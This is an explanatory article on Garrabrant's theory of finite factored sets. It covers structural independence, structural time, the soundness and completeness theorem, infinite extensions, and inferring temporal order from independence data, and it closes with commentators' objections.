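Biasing the first coin makes no difference, because a fair second coin differs from it half the time, however the first one lands. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the chance that the coins differ is 49% when the first lands heads and 51% when it lands tails, so the first coin helps you predict the XOR. In general, if the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, the difference between the last two columns is p(1 − p)(1 − 2q). Unless the first coin always lands the same way, this is zero only when q is 1/2.

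With a bias this small, the expected gap between 49% and 51% would be only about twice its standard error after 10,000 pairs of tosses, so a researcher with less data could easily conclude that the variables are independent.

Intervening can reveal that the XOR depends on the first coin even when the two are statistically independent. Garrabrant suggested to Filan that if two variables are structurally independent, tweaking one should have no effect on the other. Turning over the first coin while leaving the second alone always changes the XOR, even if both coins are fair. In the same way, flipping one of two staircase switches always changes the lamp, even if people leave both switches in random positions and the lamp is uncorrelated with either switch.

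Garrabrant treats a probability of exactly 1/2 as a special coincidence, but he acknowledged that this is awkward. A person with no reason to favour heads over tails may well assign each a probability of 1/2, and that is not a coincidence. Filan added that a computer can output only countably many different probabilities, so a theory that ignores special values could end up ignoring every probability a computer would ever assign. In reply, Garrabrant sketched a version of the theory, which he called "formal but wrong", that adds symmetries such as a rule that swapping heads and tails changes nothing.

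### Why factors are not the nodes of a graph

In the causal graph for Ann's text message, the coin and the text each have a node, but they can't both be factors, because factors are statistically independent and the text usually matches the coin. Garrabrant told Filan that he thinks of factors mostly as independent sources of randomness. When Y depends partly on an earlier variable X, one factor goes into X, and another supplies the extra randomness in Y once X is known.

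For Ann, the factors are the coin and her slip, which is 1 if she mistypes and 0 if she doesn't. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the text is the XOR of the coin and the slip. The coin therefore comes strictly before the text, just as each coin comes before the XOR. If Ann mistypes 5% of the time, the text is strong evidence about the coin. If she mistypes exactly half the time, the text is statistically independent of the coin, but the coin is still in the text's history.

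Ben shouts what he reads, and he can also make a slip. The history of his shout is {coin, Ann's slip, Ben's slip}, so the coin comes before Ann's text and her text comes before the shout. If Carl also watches the toss and texts the result, the history of his text is {coin, Carl's slip}. The histories of Ann's and Carl's texts both include the coin, so the texts aren't structurally independent, but neither comes before the other.

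The right factors are sometimes less obvious. Suppose Ann mistypes heads more often than tails. Two factors can describe this, one for whether she would mistype heads and one for whether she would mistype tails, but a single slip with a fixed probability can't. Only one of the two factors matters on each toss, so nobody can observe both at once. A modeller can turn any causal graph into a factored space by adding factors of this kind, and the bachelor's thesis proves that interventions then give the same probabilities as in the original graph. The drawback is that some of the factors describe what would have happened in circumstances that didn't arise.

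Factored spaces can also omit an order that a graph includes. In the gas grill example, the flame depends on two natural factors, the gas level and the igniter. If meat is always on the grill, the flame determines how well the meat cooks. The flame and the cooking therefore have the same history and are simultaneous, although the causal graph has an arrow from the flame to the cooking. If the modeller adds a factor for whether anybody put meat on the grill, the cooking depends on that factor as well as the flame's two, so the flame comes strictly before the cooking. Structural time can distinguish two events only if the model includes a factor that affects one and not the other.

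### In what sense this is time

Like ordinary time, structural time is transitive, so if X is no later than Y and Y is no later than Z, then X is no later than Z. Factors come first, because only a constant can be strictly before a factor. Garrabrant compared factors to prime numbers, whose only smaller divisor is 1.

MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, compares a history to a past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached an event. If one event can influence another, the past light cone of the second contains that of the first. Garrabrant illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's state at each step depends on its own previous state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells' initial states.

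A cell at step 1 has a history of 9 starting cells, in a 3 × 3 square. At step 2 the history is a 5 × 5 square of 25 starting cells. Compare a cell at step 1 with several cells in the same row at step 2:

| Distance between columns | Overlap of histories | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The larger square contains the smaller | The step 1 cell is strictly before the step 2 cell |
| 2 or 3 | Partial | Neither is before the other, and they are not structurally independent |
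| 4 or more | None | Structurally independent |

The game's own clock puts step 1 before step 2 everywhere on the board, but structural time puts one cell before another only if everything that goes into the first also goes into the second. Structural time is therefore closer to an order of dependence than to a clock. It has no durations and leaves many pairs of events unordered. In the talk, Garrabrant uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably.

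Garrabrant also shows that structural time can be recovered from structural independence alone. X is no later than Y exactly when everything structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. If h(Y) contains h(X), a variable that shares no factor with Y can't share one with X. Conversely, if h(X) contains a factor that h(Y) lacks, that factor is itself a variable that is structurally independent of Y but not of X. In the text message example, Carl's slip is structurally independent of Ann's text, and so also of the coin that went into her text. He thinks this understanding of time makes sense even outside the theory of factored sets.

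### What the theory takes as given

The theory assumes a finite set of states and a factorization of it, neither of which involves an agent, a belief or an arrow. Probabilities can be added but aren't needed to define history, structural independence and structural time, which the theory defines from the set and its factorization.

The factorization is still a strong assumption. Garrabrant objects that Pearl's method starts from a given collection of variables, which hides much of the work. His example is a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. A similar objection applies to starting from a given factorization, since a set of only twelve states has 13,638,241 of them. When a listener at the talk asked how he knew that the Game of Life had the structure he described, Garrabrant replied that he had defined it that way. To address the broader problem,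 he proposes inferring the factorization from data about which variables are independent.

Once the factorization is in place, structural time can't form a loop, because a strictly later variable always has a larger history. But this doesn't solve the chess equations. When White wants a fight, the guess, the move and the reply agree in both solutions. They are therefore a single variable, which can't form a loop by itself, but the theory gives no reason to expect one solution rather than the other. When White is cautious, the set of possible states is empty.

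## Conditional independence and the main theorem

The definition of structural independence so far applies only when you know nothing about the state of the world. A replacement for d-separation must also cover independence given what you have learned. For example, the coin and Ben's shout become independent once you know what Ann's text said. Garrabrant's theory handles such cases by letting a variable's history depend on what you know. Its main theorem shows that the resulting independences are exactly the ones that hold whatever the factors' probabilities are.

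### How learning something changes a history

Suppose you toss two coins and learn that they match. The only possible states are now HH and TT. Seeing one coin tells you how the other landed, so each coin's history has to include both coins. Each coin still fixes its own result, but if their histories therefore stayed {first coin} and {second coin}, the coins would count as independent.

Learning something doesn't always link the factors like this. If you pick a random square on a chessboard and learn that it is on one of the files a to d and one of the ranks 1 to 4, knowing the exact file doesn't help you predict the rank, because those sixteen squares include every combination of a permitted file and a permitted rank. If you learn instead that the square is black, finding out that it is on the a-file rules out the even ranks, because the black squares don't include every combination of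 file and rank.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this property disintegration. An event is a set of possible states, such as "the coins match". A set of factors J disintegrates an event C if you can take any two states in C, combine the values of J's factors in one with the values of all the other factors in the other, and always get another state in C. In symbols:

C = C_J × C_rest

Here C_J contains the combinations of values that J's factors take in C, and C_rest contains those of the remaining factors. {First coin} doesn't disintegrate "the coins match", because combining the first coin from HH with the second coin from TT gives HT, which doesn't match. The set of all factors and the empty set both disintegrate every event, since they leave nothing to combine.

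The history of X given C, written h(X | C), is the smallest set of factors that disintegrates C and fixes the value of X among the states in C. The two coins and their XOR, which is 1 if they differ, have these histories:

| What you know | History of first coin | History of second coin | History of XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First coin | Second coin | Both coins |
| The coins match | Both coins | Both coins | Empty |
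| The first coin landed heads | Empty | Second coin | Second coin |
| At least one coin landed heads | Both coins | Both coins | Both coins |

Knowledge can make a history larger or smaller. If you know that the coins match, the XOR is 0, so you need no factors to determine it. If you know that the first coin landed heads, the second coin alone determines the XOR.

The argument from mixed states, or chimeras, still proves there is a smallest set, but we now also have to show that the mixed states lie in C. Suppose J and K both disintegrate C, and s and t are states in C.

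1. Take J's factors from s and the others from t. The mixture m is in C because J disintegrates C.
2. Take K's factors from m and the others from t. The new mixture is in C because K disintegrates C.
3. This last state matches s on the factors that J and K share, and matches t everywhere else.

The shared factors therefore disintegrate C too. If J and K each fix X among the states in C, the original chimera argument shows that the shared factors also fix X.

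### Conditional structural independence

X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every possible value z of Z, the histories h(X | Z = z) and h(Y | Z = z) have no factor in common. For example, if X and Y are two coin flips and Z is the number of heads, then Z = 0 and Z = 2 each determine both flips, so both histories are empty. But when Z = 1, each flip's history contains both coins, so the flips are not structurally independent given Z.

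This definition reproduces the three basic patterns of d-separation. In the text message example, the factors are the coin and one possible slip each for Ann, Ben and Carl. In the collider example, the factors are two separate coins.

| Pattern | What you know | Histories | Structurally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: coin → Ann's text → Ben's shout | Ann's text | Coin: {coin, Ann's slip}; Ben's shout: {Ben's slip} | Yes |
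| Fork: Ann's text ← coin → Carl's text | The coin | Ann's text: {Ann's slip}; Carl's text: {Carl's slip} | Yes |
| Collider: first coin → match ← second coin | Whether they match | Each coin: {first coin, second coin} | No |

In the chain, learning the text makes the coin and Ann's slip dependent. If the text says heads, either the coin landed heads and Ann typed correctly, or it landed tails and she slipped. Ben's slip stays independent of both, so the text screens off the coin from the shout.

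The definition also works for the list of numbers and its mean, where every causal graph fails. X records two coins, Y is their mean, and Z is the mean plus some noise from a third factor. If the mean is 1/2, the history of X is the two coins and the history of Z is the noise. If the mean is 0 or 1, X is certain and its history is empty. The histories never overlap, so X and Z are structurally independent given Y. Once you know X, the mean is certain and has an empty history, so Y and Z are structurally independent given X. If you know nothing, the history of Z contains both coins, so Z is not structurally independent of X and Y. Together, these three facts contradict the intersection axiom.

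A perfect simulation of a player's choice is not a problem either, because the simulated and real choices are the same partition. Given the simulated choice, the real choice has an empty history and is structurally independent of the player's payment. D-separation (with a capital D) could fail to detect this independence.

This depends on the simulation being perfect. If a glitch can make the real choice differ from the simulated one, the glitch is another factor, and it belongs to the histories of both the real choice and the payment even after you learn the simulated choice. The structural independence then disappears, even if the glitch happens only once in a billion runs, because histories don't take probabilities into account. Structural independence therefore can't represent two variables being almost independent.

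### The soundness and completeness theorem

A probability distribution factorises over a factored space if it makes the factors statistically independent of one another. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that these two statements are equivalent:

1. X and Y are structurally independent given Z.
2. X and Y are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that factorises over the space.

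The step from the first statement to the second is soundness, and the reverse is completeness. The theorem has the same form as the one behind d-separation, but X, Y and Z can be any variables, including sums, means and copies, not only the nodes of a graph. Garrabrant first proved it for the 2021 theory. Matthias Mayer, one of his co-authors, later developed a more elegant proof, which establishes the result for events A, B and C and then extends it to variables.

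The proof defines the independence of A and B given C by an equation that avoids dividing by P(C), which could be zero:

P(A and C) × P(B and C) = P(A and B and C) × P(C)

**Soundness.** Let J be the history of A given C. If the two histories don't overlap, the history of B given C lies entirely among the other factors. Define four probabilities:

- c is the probability that J's factors take values that C allows.
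- a is the probability that they take values that C allows and that make A happen.
- d is the probability that the other factors take values that C allows.
- b is the probability that they take values that C allows and that make B happen.

Because J disintegrates C, the two groups of factors can meet their conditions separately. So P(C) = cd, P(A and C) = ad, P(B and C) = bc, and P(A and B and C) = ab. The products P(A and C) · P(B and C) and P(C) · P(A and B and C) therefore both equal abcd, which proves that A and B are independent given C.

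The proof would fail without disintegration. For example, if C is the event that two independent fair coins match, C allows either result for each coin, so c and d are both 1, but P(C) is only 1/2.

**Completeness** is the harder direction. A factor is relevant to A given C if changing only that factor's probabilities can change P(A | C). The proof assumes that A and B are independent given C in every distribution that factorises, and it has three steps.

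The first step shows that no single change to one factor's probabilities can affect both P(A | C) and P(B | C). Suppose that replacing one coin with a more biased coin made both A and B more likely. You could choose at random which of the two coins to toss. Seeing A happen would then be evidence that you had tossed the more biased coin, which would make B more likely too, so A and B would be dependent. But choosing randomly between two coins gives the same probabilities as tossing one coin with an intermediate bias. This distribution also factorises, so A and B would have to be independent in it, which is a contradiction. In algebraic terms, if P and Q are distributions that differ only in one factor and both give C a positive probability, their average is also a factorising distribution, and independence in all three leads to

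(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) × (P(B | C) − Q(B | C)) = 0

so at least one of the differences is zero.

The next step shows that a factor can't be relevant to A under some probabilities and to B under others. If one change to the factor affects A, all sufficiently similar changes do too, so none of these can affect B. Multiplying out the denominators turns the effect on B into a polynomial in the probabilities. This polynomial is zero throughout the region of similar changes, so it is zero everywhere, and the factor never affects B. Each factor is therefore irrelevant to A or to B.

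The last step shows that the relevant factors are exactly the history. Factors outside the history have no effect, because their contribution d cancels in P(A | C) = ad/cd = a/c. The proof of the converse uses a distribution that gives every state a positive probability. Conditional on C, the relevant factors are then independent of the irrelevant ones, so any values that C allows for one group can occur with any values it allows for the other. This means that the relevant factors disintegrate C. The relevant factors also determine whether A happens, given C. If all the probability is on one state in C where A happens, P(A | C) is 1, and changing the irrelevant factors to other values that C allows can't alter this. Since the history is the smallest set with these two properties, every factor in it is relevant.

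No factor is relevant to both A and B, so their histories can't overlap. The result extends from events to variables because a variable's history is the union of the histories of its possible values.

### Why a small range of probabilities is enough

For completeness, it is enough to check a small range of the distributions that factorise. If X and Y are independent given Z throughout a non-empty open set of these distributions, they are structurally independent given Z. For each distribution in an open set, the set also contains all the factorising distributions close enough to it.

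The first coin and the XOR show how this works. If the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, the variables are independent only if p(1 − p)(1 − 2q) = 0. Start with two fair coins and gradually increase both probabilities to 0.7, so that p = q = 0.5 + 0.2λ, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The expression becomes

−0.1λ + 0.016λ³

This polynomial is zero only at λ = 0, 2.5 and −2.5. The coin and the XOR are independent at λ = 0 but become dependent as soon as λ increases. They could be independent throughout an interval of λ values, however short, only if the polynomial had infinitely many zeros, which would make it zero everywhere.

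The general proof is the same. Let Q be a distribution in the open set and P any other factorising distribution. Change each factor's probabilities linearly from their values under Q to their values under P as λ goes from 0 to 1. The difference between the two sides of the independence equation is then a polynomial in λ, of degree at most twice the number of factors. It is zero for every small positive λ, because those distributions are still in the open set, so it is zero everywhere, including at λ = 1, where the distribution is P. Since P could be any factorising distribution, X and Y are independent given Z in all of them, and by the main theorem they are structurally independent given Z.

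So accidental independences are fragile in the sense that some small adjustment to the factors' probabilities always destroys them. This doesn't give researchers an easy test, because a single dataset comes from one distribution, and the factors are often hidden, so researchers may be unable to adjust them.

### Rules for statistical and structural independence

The intersection axiom is one of six rules that Garrabrant and colleagues use to compare the three kinds of independence. Each statement in the table can also be conditional on another variable.

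| Rule | Statement | Statistical independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y, then Y ⊥ X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, Z), then X ⊥ Z given Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | If X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ Z given Y, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | Yes | No |
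| Composition | If X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z, then X ⊥ (Y, Z) | No | Yes | Yes |

The main theorem implies that structural independence obeys the first four rules. For example, if X is independent of Y and Z together in every factorising distribution, then X is also independent of Y alone in each.

Statistical independence breaks the composition rule, as an encrypted message shows. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin to get a key of 0 or 1, then sends the XOR of the key and a secret one-bit message. Because the coin is fair, an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted bit learns nothing about the message. Someone who sees only the key learns nothing about it either, but anyone who has both can work it out. The message is therefore independent of the key and of the encrypted bit separately, but not of the two together.

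Under structural independence, the factors in this example are the message and the key. The encrypted bit has both in its history, so it isn't structurally independent of the message, and the composition rule doesn't apply. The rule holds in general because the history of two variables taken together is the union of their separate histories. If the history of X shares no factor with the history of Y or the history of Z, it shares none with their union.

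According to Garrabrant and colleagues, statistical independence is about whether one variable provides information about another, while structural independence is about whether the same source of randomness influences both. They note that structural independence differs from statistical independence on only one of the six rules, while d-separation differs on two. This counts in its favour as a model of statistical independence, but the remaining difference matters in cryptography. If the key is 1 with probability 60% and both messages are equally likely, an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted 1 can guess that the message was 0 and be right 60% of the time. Ann chose a fair coin to prevent this, so the secrecy depends on an exact probability, which histories can't represent.

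### Turning a causal graph into a factored space

Garrabrant and colleagues convert a finite causal graph into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for every combination of values its parents can take. Each factor determines the variable's value when the parents take that combination.

Take the graph X → Y, where X is a biased coin and Y is Ann's text about it, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin has no parents, so it gets one factor. The text gets two, because its parent has two possible values:

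- **F** is the result of the coin.
- **G₀** is what Ann will text if the coin lands tails.
- **G₁** is what she will text if it lands heads.

X is equal to F. Y is equal to G₀ if F = 0 and to G₁ if F = 1. Suppose that P(X = 1) = 0.3, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.2 and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9. These numbers become the probabilities that F, G₀ and G₁ are 1, and multiplying them gives the probability of each of the eight states:

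| F | G₀ | G₁ | Probability | Text (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 | 1 |

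The states in which Ann texts heads have a total probability of 0.014 + 0.126 + 0.216 + 0.054 = 0.41. The original graph gives the same answer, since 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

The history of the coin is {F}. The history of the text is {F, G₀, G₁}, because changing any one of the three factors can change the text. The coin therefore comes strictly before the text in structural time. In a larger graph, a variable's history contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors, the variables from which you can reach it by following arrows forward. One variable in the graph is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before the other in structural time. Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third set exactly when they are structurally independent given that third set.

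The factored space also covers variables that have no node in the graph. Its eight states can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, one of which separates the states where Ann's text matched the coin from those where it didn't. However, the factored space requires more factors. A variable with ten binary parents needs 1,024, one for each combination of the parents' values.

Garrabrant and colleagues state that the distributions that fit the graph correspond one-to-one to those that factorise over the new space. This is true if every combination of parent values has a positive probability. But if the coin could never land heads, G₁ could have any probability without affecting the coin or the text, so the correspondence would not be one-to-one. This mistake doesn't affect their other results, which only need at least one matching distribution on the new space.

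The arrows determine the order of events in the construction. A modeller could reverse the arrow and start with a factor for the text, which is 1 with probability 0.41. Two more factors would give the coin's result for each possible text, with heads having probability about 0.05 if the text says tails and 0.66 if it says heads. This space fits the data equally well but puts the text before the coin.

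Factored spaces can represent every pattern of independence that a causal graph can, and some that no graph can. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the second claim with a single factor that takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and a variable that records whether the factor is greater than 0. Knowing the factor determines the variable, so the variable is independent of itself given the factor. No graph can express this because no set of other nodes separates a node from itself. A defender of causal graphs could dismiss a variable's independence from itself as a technicality. The example of the mean is more convincing because it involves only independences between different variables.

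### Infinitely many factors

The proofs above assume a finite number of factors, and the theorem fails without this assumption. Suppose the factors are an infinite sequence of independent bits, and consider the questions "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" Answering either question with certainty in every state requires every bit, so both have the complete set of bits as their history. They are therefore not structurally independent.

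With infinitely many bits, the events "all the bits are 0" and "all the bits are 1" are nevertheless statistically independent in every distribution that factorises. The first event has a positive probability only if the later bits are more and more certain to be 0. For example, if the chance of a 1 is 1/2 for the first bit, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, all the bits are 0 with a probability of about 29%. The second event has a positive probability only if the later bits are more and more certain to be 1. The later bits can't meet both conditions, so at least one of the events has probability zero, which makes it independent of every other event. With two fair bits, by contrast, each event has a probability of 1/4 and they can't happen together, so they are dependent.

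The question "Are there finitely many ones?" causes a different problem, because no smallest set of bits determines the answer. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, an event that doesn't depend on any finite number of independent bits has probability 0 or 1. If every bit is fair, there are infinitely many ones with probability 1. If the bits' chances of being one are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, there are finitely many with probability 1. In either case the answer is statistically independent of every variable, including itself, even though some sequences give one answer and some give the other.

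*Countably Factored Spaces*, a follow-up to Garrabrant's work, proposes extending it to compact metric spaces, which include the set of all infinite bit sequences. It claims that history, orthogonality and time all remain well defined with countably many factors. The question of whether a sequence has finitely many ones is a counterexample unless the extension excludes some questions or changes the definition of history.

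Mayer (2024) developed a more general theory that works for any collection of independent factors, finite or infinite. He proves that X and Y are guaranteed to be independent given Z, by the independence of the factors alone, if and only if their conditional histories almost surely (with probability 1) have no factor in common. The paper's online summary, *a theory of structural independence*, compares this result to d-separation, which identifies the independences that a causal graph guarantees.

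In Mayer's theory, a conditional history is a random set of factors, because it can depend on what happens. In the finite example of Ann's text, the history of the text is {G₀} given that the coin landed tails and {G₁} given that it landed heads. The history of the text given the coin is therefore {G₀} with probability 0.7 and {G₁} with probability 0.3.

Ignoring events of probability zero removes the problems with the infinite sequence. The answer to "Are there finitely many ones?" is almost surely constant, so it has an empty history. The answer to at least one of the questions "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" is also almost surely constant and has an empty history, so the histories of these two questions no longer overlap.

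The extension requires the modeller to specify which events have probability zero. Without this information, a smallest conditional history may not exist in an infinite space, unlike in a finite one. Mayer specifies these events with a reference probability distribution. The histories depend only on which events have probability zero under this distribution, so the modeller doesn't have to know how likely the other events are.

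## Inferring time and concepts from independence data

The main theorem starts with a factored space and derives which variables must be independent. Scientists usually face the reverse problem, because they can measure which variables are independent but can't see the factors. Garrabrant proposes a way to infer structural time from independences without starting from a list of factors or even variables.

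### From independences to an order

The method has three steps:

1. List the possible observations and treat every partition of them as a variable.
2. Record which variables are independent, alone or given a third variable, and which aren't. Turn each fact into a rule about histories. If X and Y are independent, for example, the rule is that their histories share no factor.
3. Consider every factored space that obeys the rules. If X is strictly before Y in all of them, conclude that X comes before Y.

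The second step goes further than the main theorem by assuming that no independence in the data is a coincidence of the particular probabilities. This assumption is the method's version of faithfulness.

The factored spaces in the third step can have more states than observations. Garrabrant defines a model as a factored space together with a function from its states to the observations. Several states can map to the same observation, so a model can contain hidden factors. If one model satisfies the rules, infinitely many do, because you can always add a factor that has no effect on the observations. The method can therefore recover only what all these models have in common, rather than one particular factored space. New rules can only remove models, so an order that follows from a few rules still follows when the observer learns more rules.

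### A lamp and a hidden switch

Recall the staircase lamp that is lit exactly when its two switches are in different positions. Suppose an observer records the top switch and the lamp many times without knowing that there is a bottom switch. Let X be the top switch (1 for up), Y the lamp (1 for lit), and V whether these two bits match:

| Top switch (X) | Lamp (Y) | Match (V) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
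| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | No | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | No | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 9% |

The top switch is down 10% of the time, and the bits match 10% of the time. Both happen 1% of the time, which is 10% × 10%, so X and V are independent. (When each variable has two values, checking one combination is enough.) The lamp is off 82% of the time. If Y and V were independent, the lamp would be off and the bits would match 82% × 10% = 8.2% of the time, but the table gives 1%, so Y and V are dependent. The same calculation shows that X and Y are dependent.

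Now take any model that obeys these rules, and write H_X, H_Y and H_V for the three histories.

1. X and V are independent, so H_X and H_V share no factor.
2. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, so every factor in H_X is in H_Y or H_V. None is in H_V, so H_Y contains all of H_X.
3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out V, so every factor in H_V is in H_X or H_Y. None is in H_X, so H_Y contains all of H_V.
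4. V varies, so H_V contains at least one factor. That factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so X is strictly before Y.

Swapping X and V in this argument shows that V is also strictly before Y. The observer has in effect discovered the bottom switch, because the bits match if and only if the bottom switch is down. You get the percentages in the table if each switch is up 90% of the time, independently of the other.

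The four observations have four factorizations, and only the one with X and V as factors obeys the rules. Taking X and Y as factors would make the top switch independent of the lamp, and taking Y and V would make the lamp independent of the match. If the complete result were the only factor, X and V would share it. Larger models can also fit, such as one where the top switch is down only when two hidden coins, with 20% and 50% chances of tails, both land tails. X then has two factors in its history instead of one, but it still comes before the lamp.

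### What a causal graph of the same data shows

We can't determine the direction of causation using a causal graph with only X and Y as nodes. If we draw the arrow from the switch to the lamp, we use the probability that the lamp is lit, which is 90% when the switch is down and 10% when it is up. If we draw the arrow the other way, we use the probability that the switch is down, which is 50% when the lamp is lit and about 1.2% when the lamp is off. Both graphs reproduce the table exactly, and so does a graph with a hidden common cause.

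In MIRI's transcript of his talk, Garrabrant argues that starting from a given list of variables has kept people from asking whether X is independent of the XOR of X and Y. Someone who does ask can add that XOR, V, to the graph as a third node. X and V are independent until Y is known and dependent afterwards, so given faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the graph must be the collider X → Y ← V. This graph is a perfect map of the data. Garrabrant's method has an advantage here because it includes V from the start, whereas a person drawing a graph has to think of it. He acknowledges that Pearl's approach can sometimes find an order that his can't, because Pearl's treats the choice of variables as extra information.

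### Adding a third bit

Garrabrant's second example has three bits and uses conditional independence. On the staircase, the third bit Z could be the reading of a light sensor that sometimes fails. The reading depends on X and on V, but is independent of each once the lamp's state is known. From these facts and the independence of X and V, Garrabrant proves that X comes before Y and Y comes before Z.

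The first half of the proof is the same as before, and it also shows that the lamp's history consists of exactly the factors behind X and V. The second half is about the sensor:

1. Once the lamp's state is known, X and V determine each other, like two coins that are known to match. The history of X given the lamp's state therefore contains every factor in the lamp's history.
2. Z is independent of X given the lamp's state, so none of those factors can change the reading while the lamp stays as it is.
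3. Z does depend on X when nothing is known, so at least one of those factors can change the reading. It must do this by switching the lamp on or off. Any other factor that switches the lamp can then change the reading in the same way, so the history of Z contains the whole history of Y.
4. The sensor can fail even when the lamp's state is known, so Z has at least one further factor, and Y is strictly before Z.

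To show that the rules are consistent, Garrabrant gives a model with 12 states for the 8 possible observations. Its third factor has three values. In the staircase example, they would mean that the sensor is stuck at "off", stuck at "on" or working. When the lamp is lit, a working sensor and one stuck at "on" give the same reading, so the observer can't tell these states apart.

### Blue and grue

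Garrabrant suggests that the method can also show which concepts are more basic. Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 in either blue or green, and chooses the number and the colour independently. Garrabrant borrows terms from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and calls a symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1.

The definitions of "bleen" and "grue" work equally well in reverse, even though the words sound contrived. Someone who grew up with these words could define a blue symbol as a bleen 0 or a grue 1. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary.

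The data can give a reason to treat colour and bleenness differently. If colour and number are independent, and 30% of the symbols are 0 and 80% are blue, then 38% are bleen. Colour isn't independent of bleenness, because 24% of the symbols are both blue and bleen, while independence would require 30.4%. Colour and number therefore both come strictly before bleenness, by the same argument as for the lamp. Garrabrant hopes this will help answer the claim that there is no principled difference between blue and grue, as Pearl's work answered the slogan that correlation doesn't imply causation.

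The result depends on how the machine works. If it chose the number and bleenness independently and then worked out which ink to use, colour would come last. Goodman's original puzzle is harder than this version. He defined an object as grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did. All the evidence comes from objects examined before that date, and each of these is green exactly when it is grue, so no test of independence can tell the two variables apart.

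### Independence by coincidence

If both switches were up exactly half the time, X, Y and V would be pairwise independent. No model can satisfy the resulting rules, because H_X would have to lie within the union of H_Y and H_V while sharing no factor with either. H_X would therefore be empty, and the top switch could never move.

A fair die causes the same problem. Whether the roll is odd is independent of which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} it belongs to, and also of which of the pairs {1, 4}, {3, 6} and {5, 2} it belongs to. By the composition rule, whether the roll is odd should then be independent of both groupings together, but these determine the exact number.

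In a comment on MIRI's transcript, cousin_it raised a more realistic case. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Suppose that 30% of people are above both medians, 30% are below both, and 20% are in each of the other two groups. X and Y are each independent of whether the two answers match, since 30% is 50% × 60%. The argument for the lamp would put height before age and age before height. No model obeys these rules, so both orders hold trivially under Garrabrant's definition. An analyst has to check that at least one model obeys the rules before trusting any result.

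The method can also miss a real order. X is independent of V only if Y is equally likely to differ from X whatever X is. In another of cousin_it's examples, X is whether a person has a car on Monday and Y is whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without a car are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, the independence fails, and the method can't put Monday before Tuesday. Garrabrant replied that he claims only that the independence implies the order, not the reverse. But cousin_it wanted to know why some numerical coincidences count as evidence and others as accidents.

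The lamp example shows that the time order doesn't follow from the probabilities alone. In the graph where the switch causes the lamp, the chances of a lit lamp are 90% and 10%. If the modeller treats these as two separate numbers, it is a coincidence that they add up to 100% and so make X and V independent. In the graph with the arrow reversed, 50% and 1.2% produce the same independence by a less obvious coincidence. You can turn either graph into a factored space that gives the right probability for every observation, but Garrabrant's method rejects both spaces because X and V share a factor in each, which would make their independence an accident. The assumption that independence isn't accidental is correct for the lamp, because a single bottom switch explains why 90% and 10% add up to 100%.

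Garrabrant replied to cousin_it that what counts as a coincidence depends on the kind of structure you are looking for. He suggested a third kind besides causal graphs and factored spaces, a factored space with symmetries, which develops the idea he sketched for Filan. Some symmetries swap the values of a factor. Swapping heads and tails forces a probability of 1/2, and a factor with ten interchangeable values can give a switch that is up exactly 90% of the time. Rational probabilities would then no longer be exceptional. Other symmetries swap whole factors, which makes their probabilities equal, as with repeated tosses of the same coin.

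In such a theory, variables could be independent either because their histories don't overlap or because of a symmetry. The theory could then describe two fair switches without contradiction. But an observer who found two variables independent could no longer conclude that their histories don't overlap, so the data would support fewer conclusions about time. Garrabrant described this as a promising direction for research and left it out of the 2021 theory.

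### What it means to come before

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an account of the theory in the comments. Causal graphs and factored spaces both treat observations as functions of independent sources of noise, but factored spaces drop the causal graph's assumptions about which variables feed into which.

In reply, cousin_it doubted that history captures causation. Suppose Alice looks inside three envelopes and Bob looks inside the same three and seven others. Judged by their histories, Alice's knowledge comes strictly before Bob's. This order stays the same if Bob opens all ten first and then tells Alice what is in three of them, even though his knowledge then causes hers. To cousin_it, the relation seemed closer to depending on fewer basic facts.

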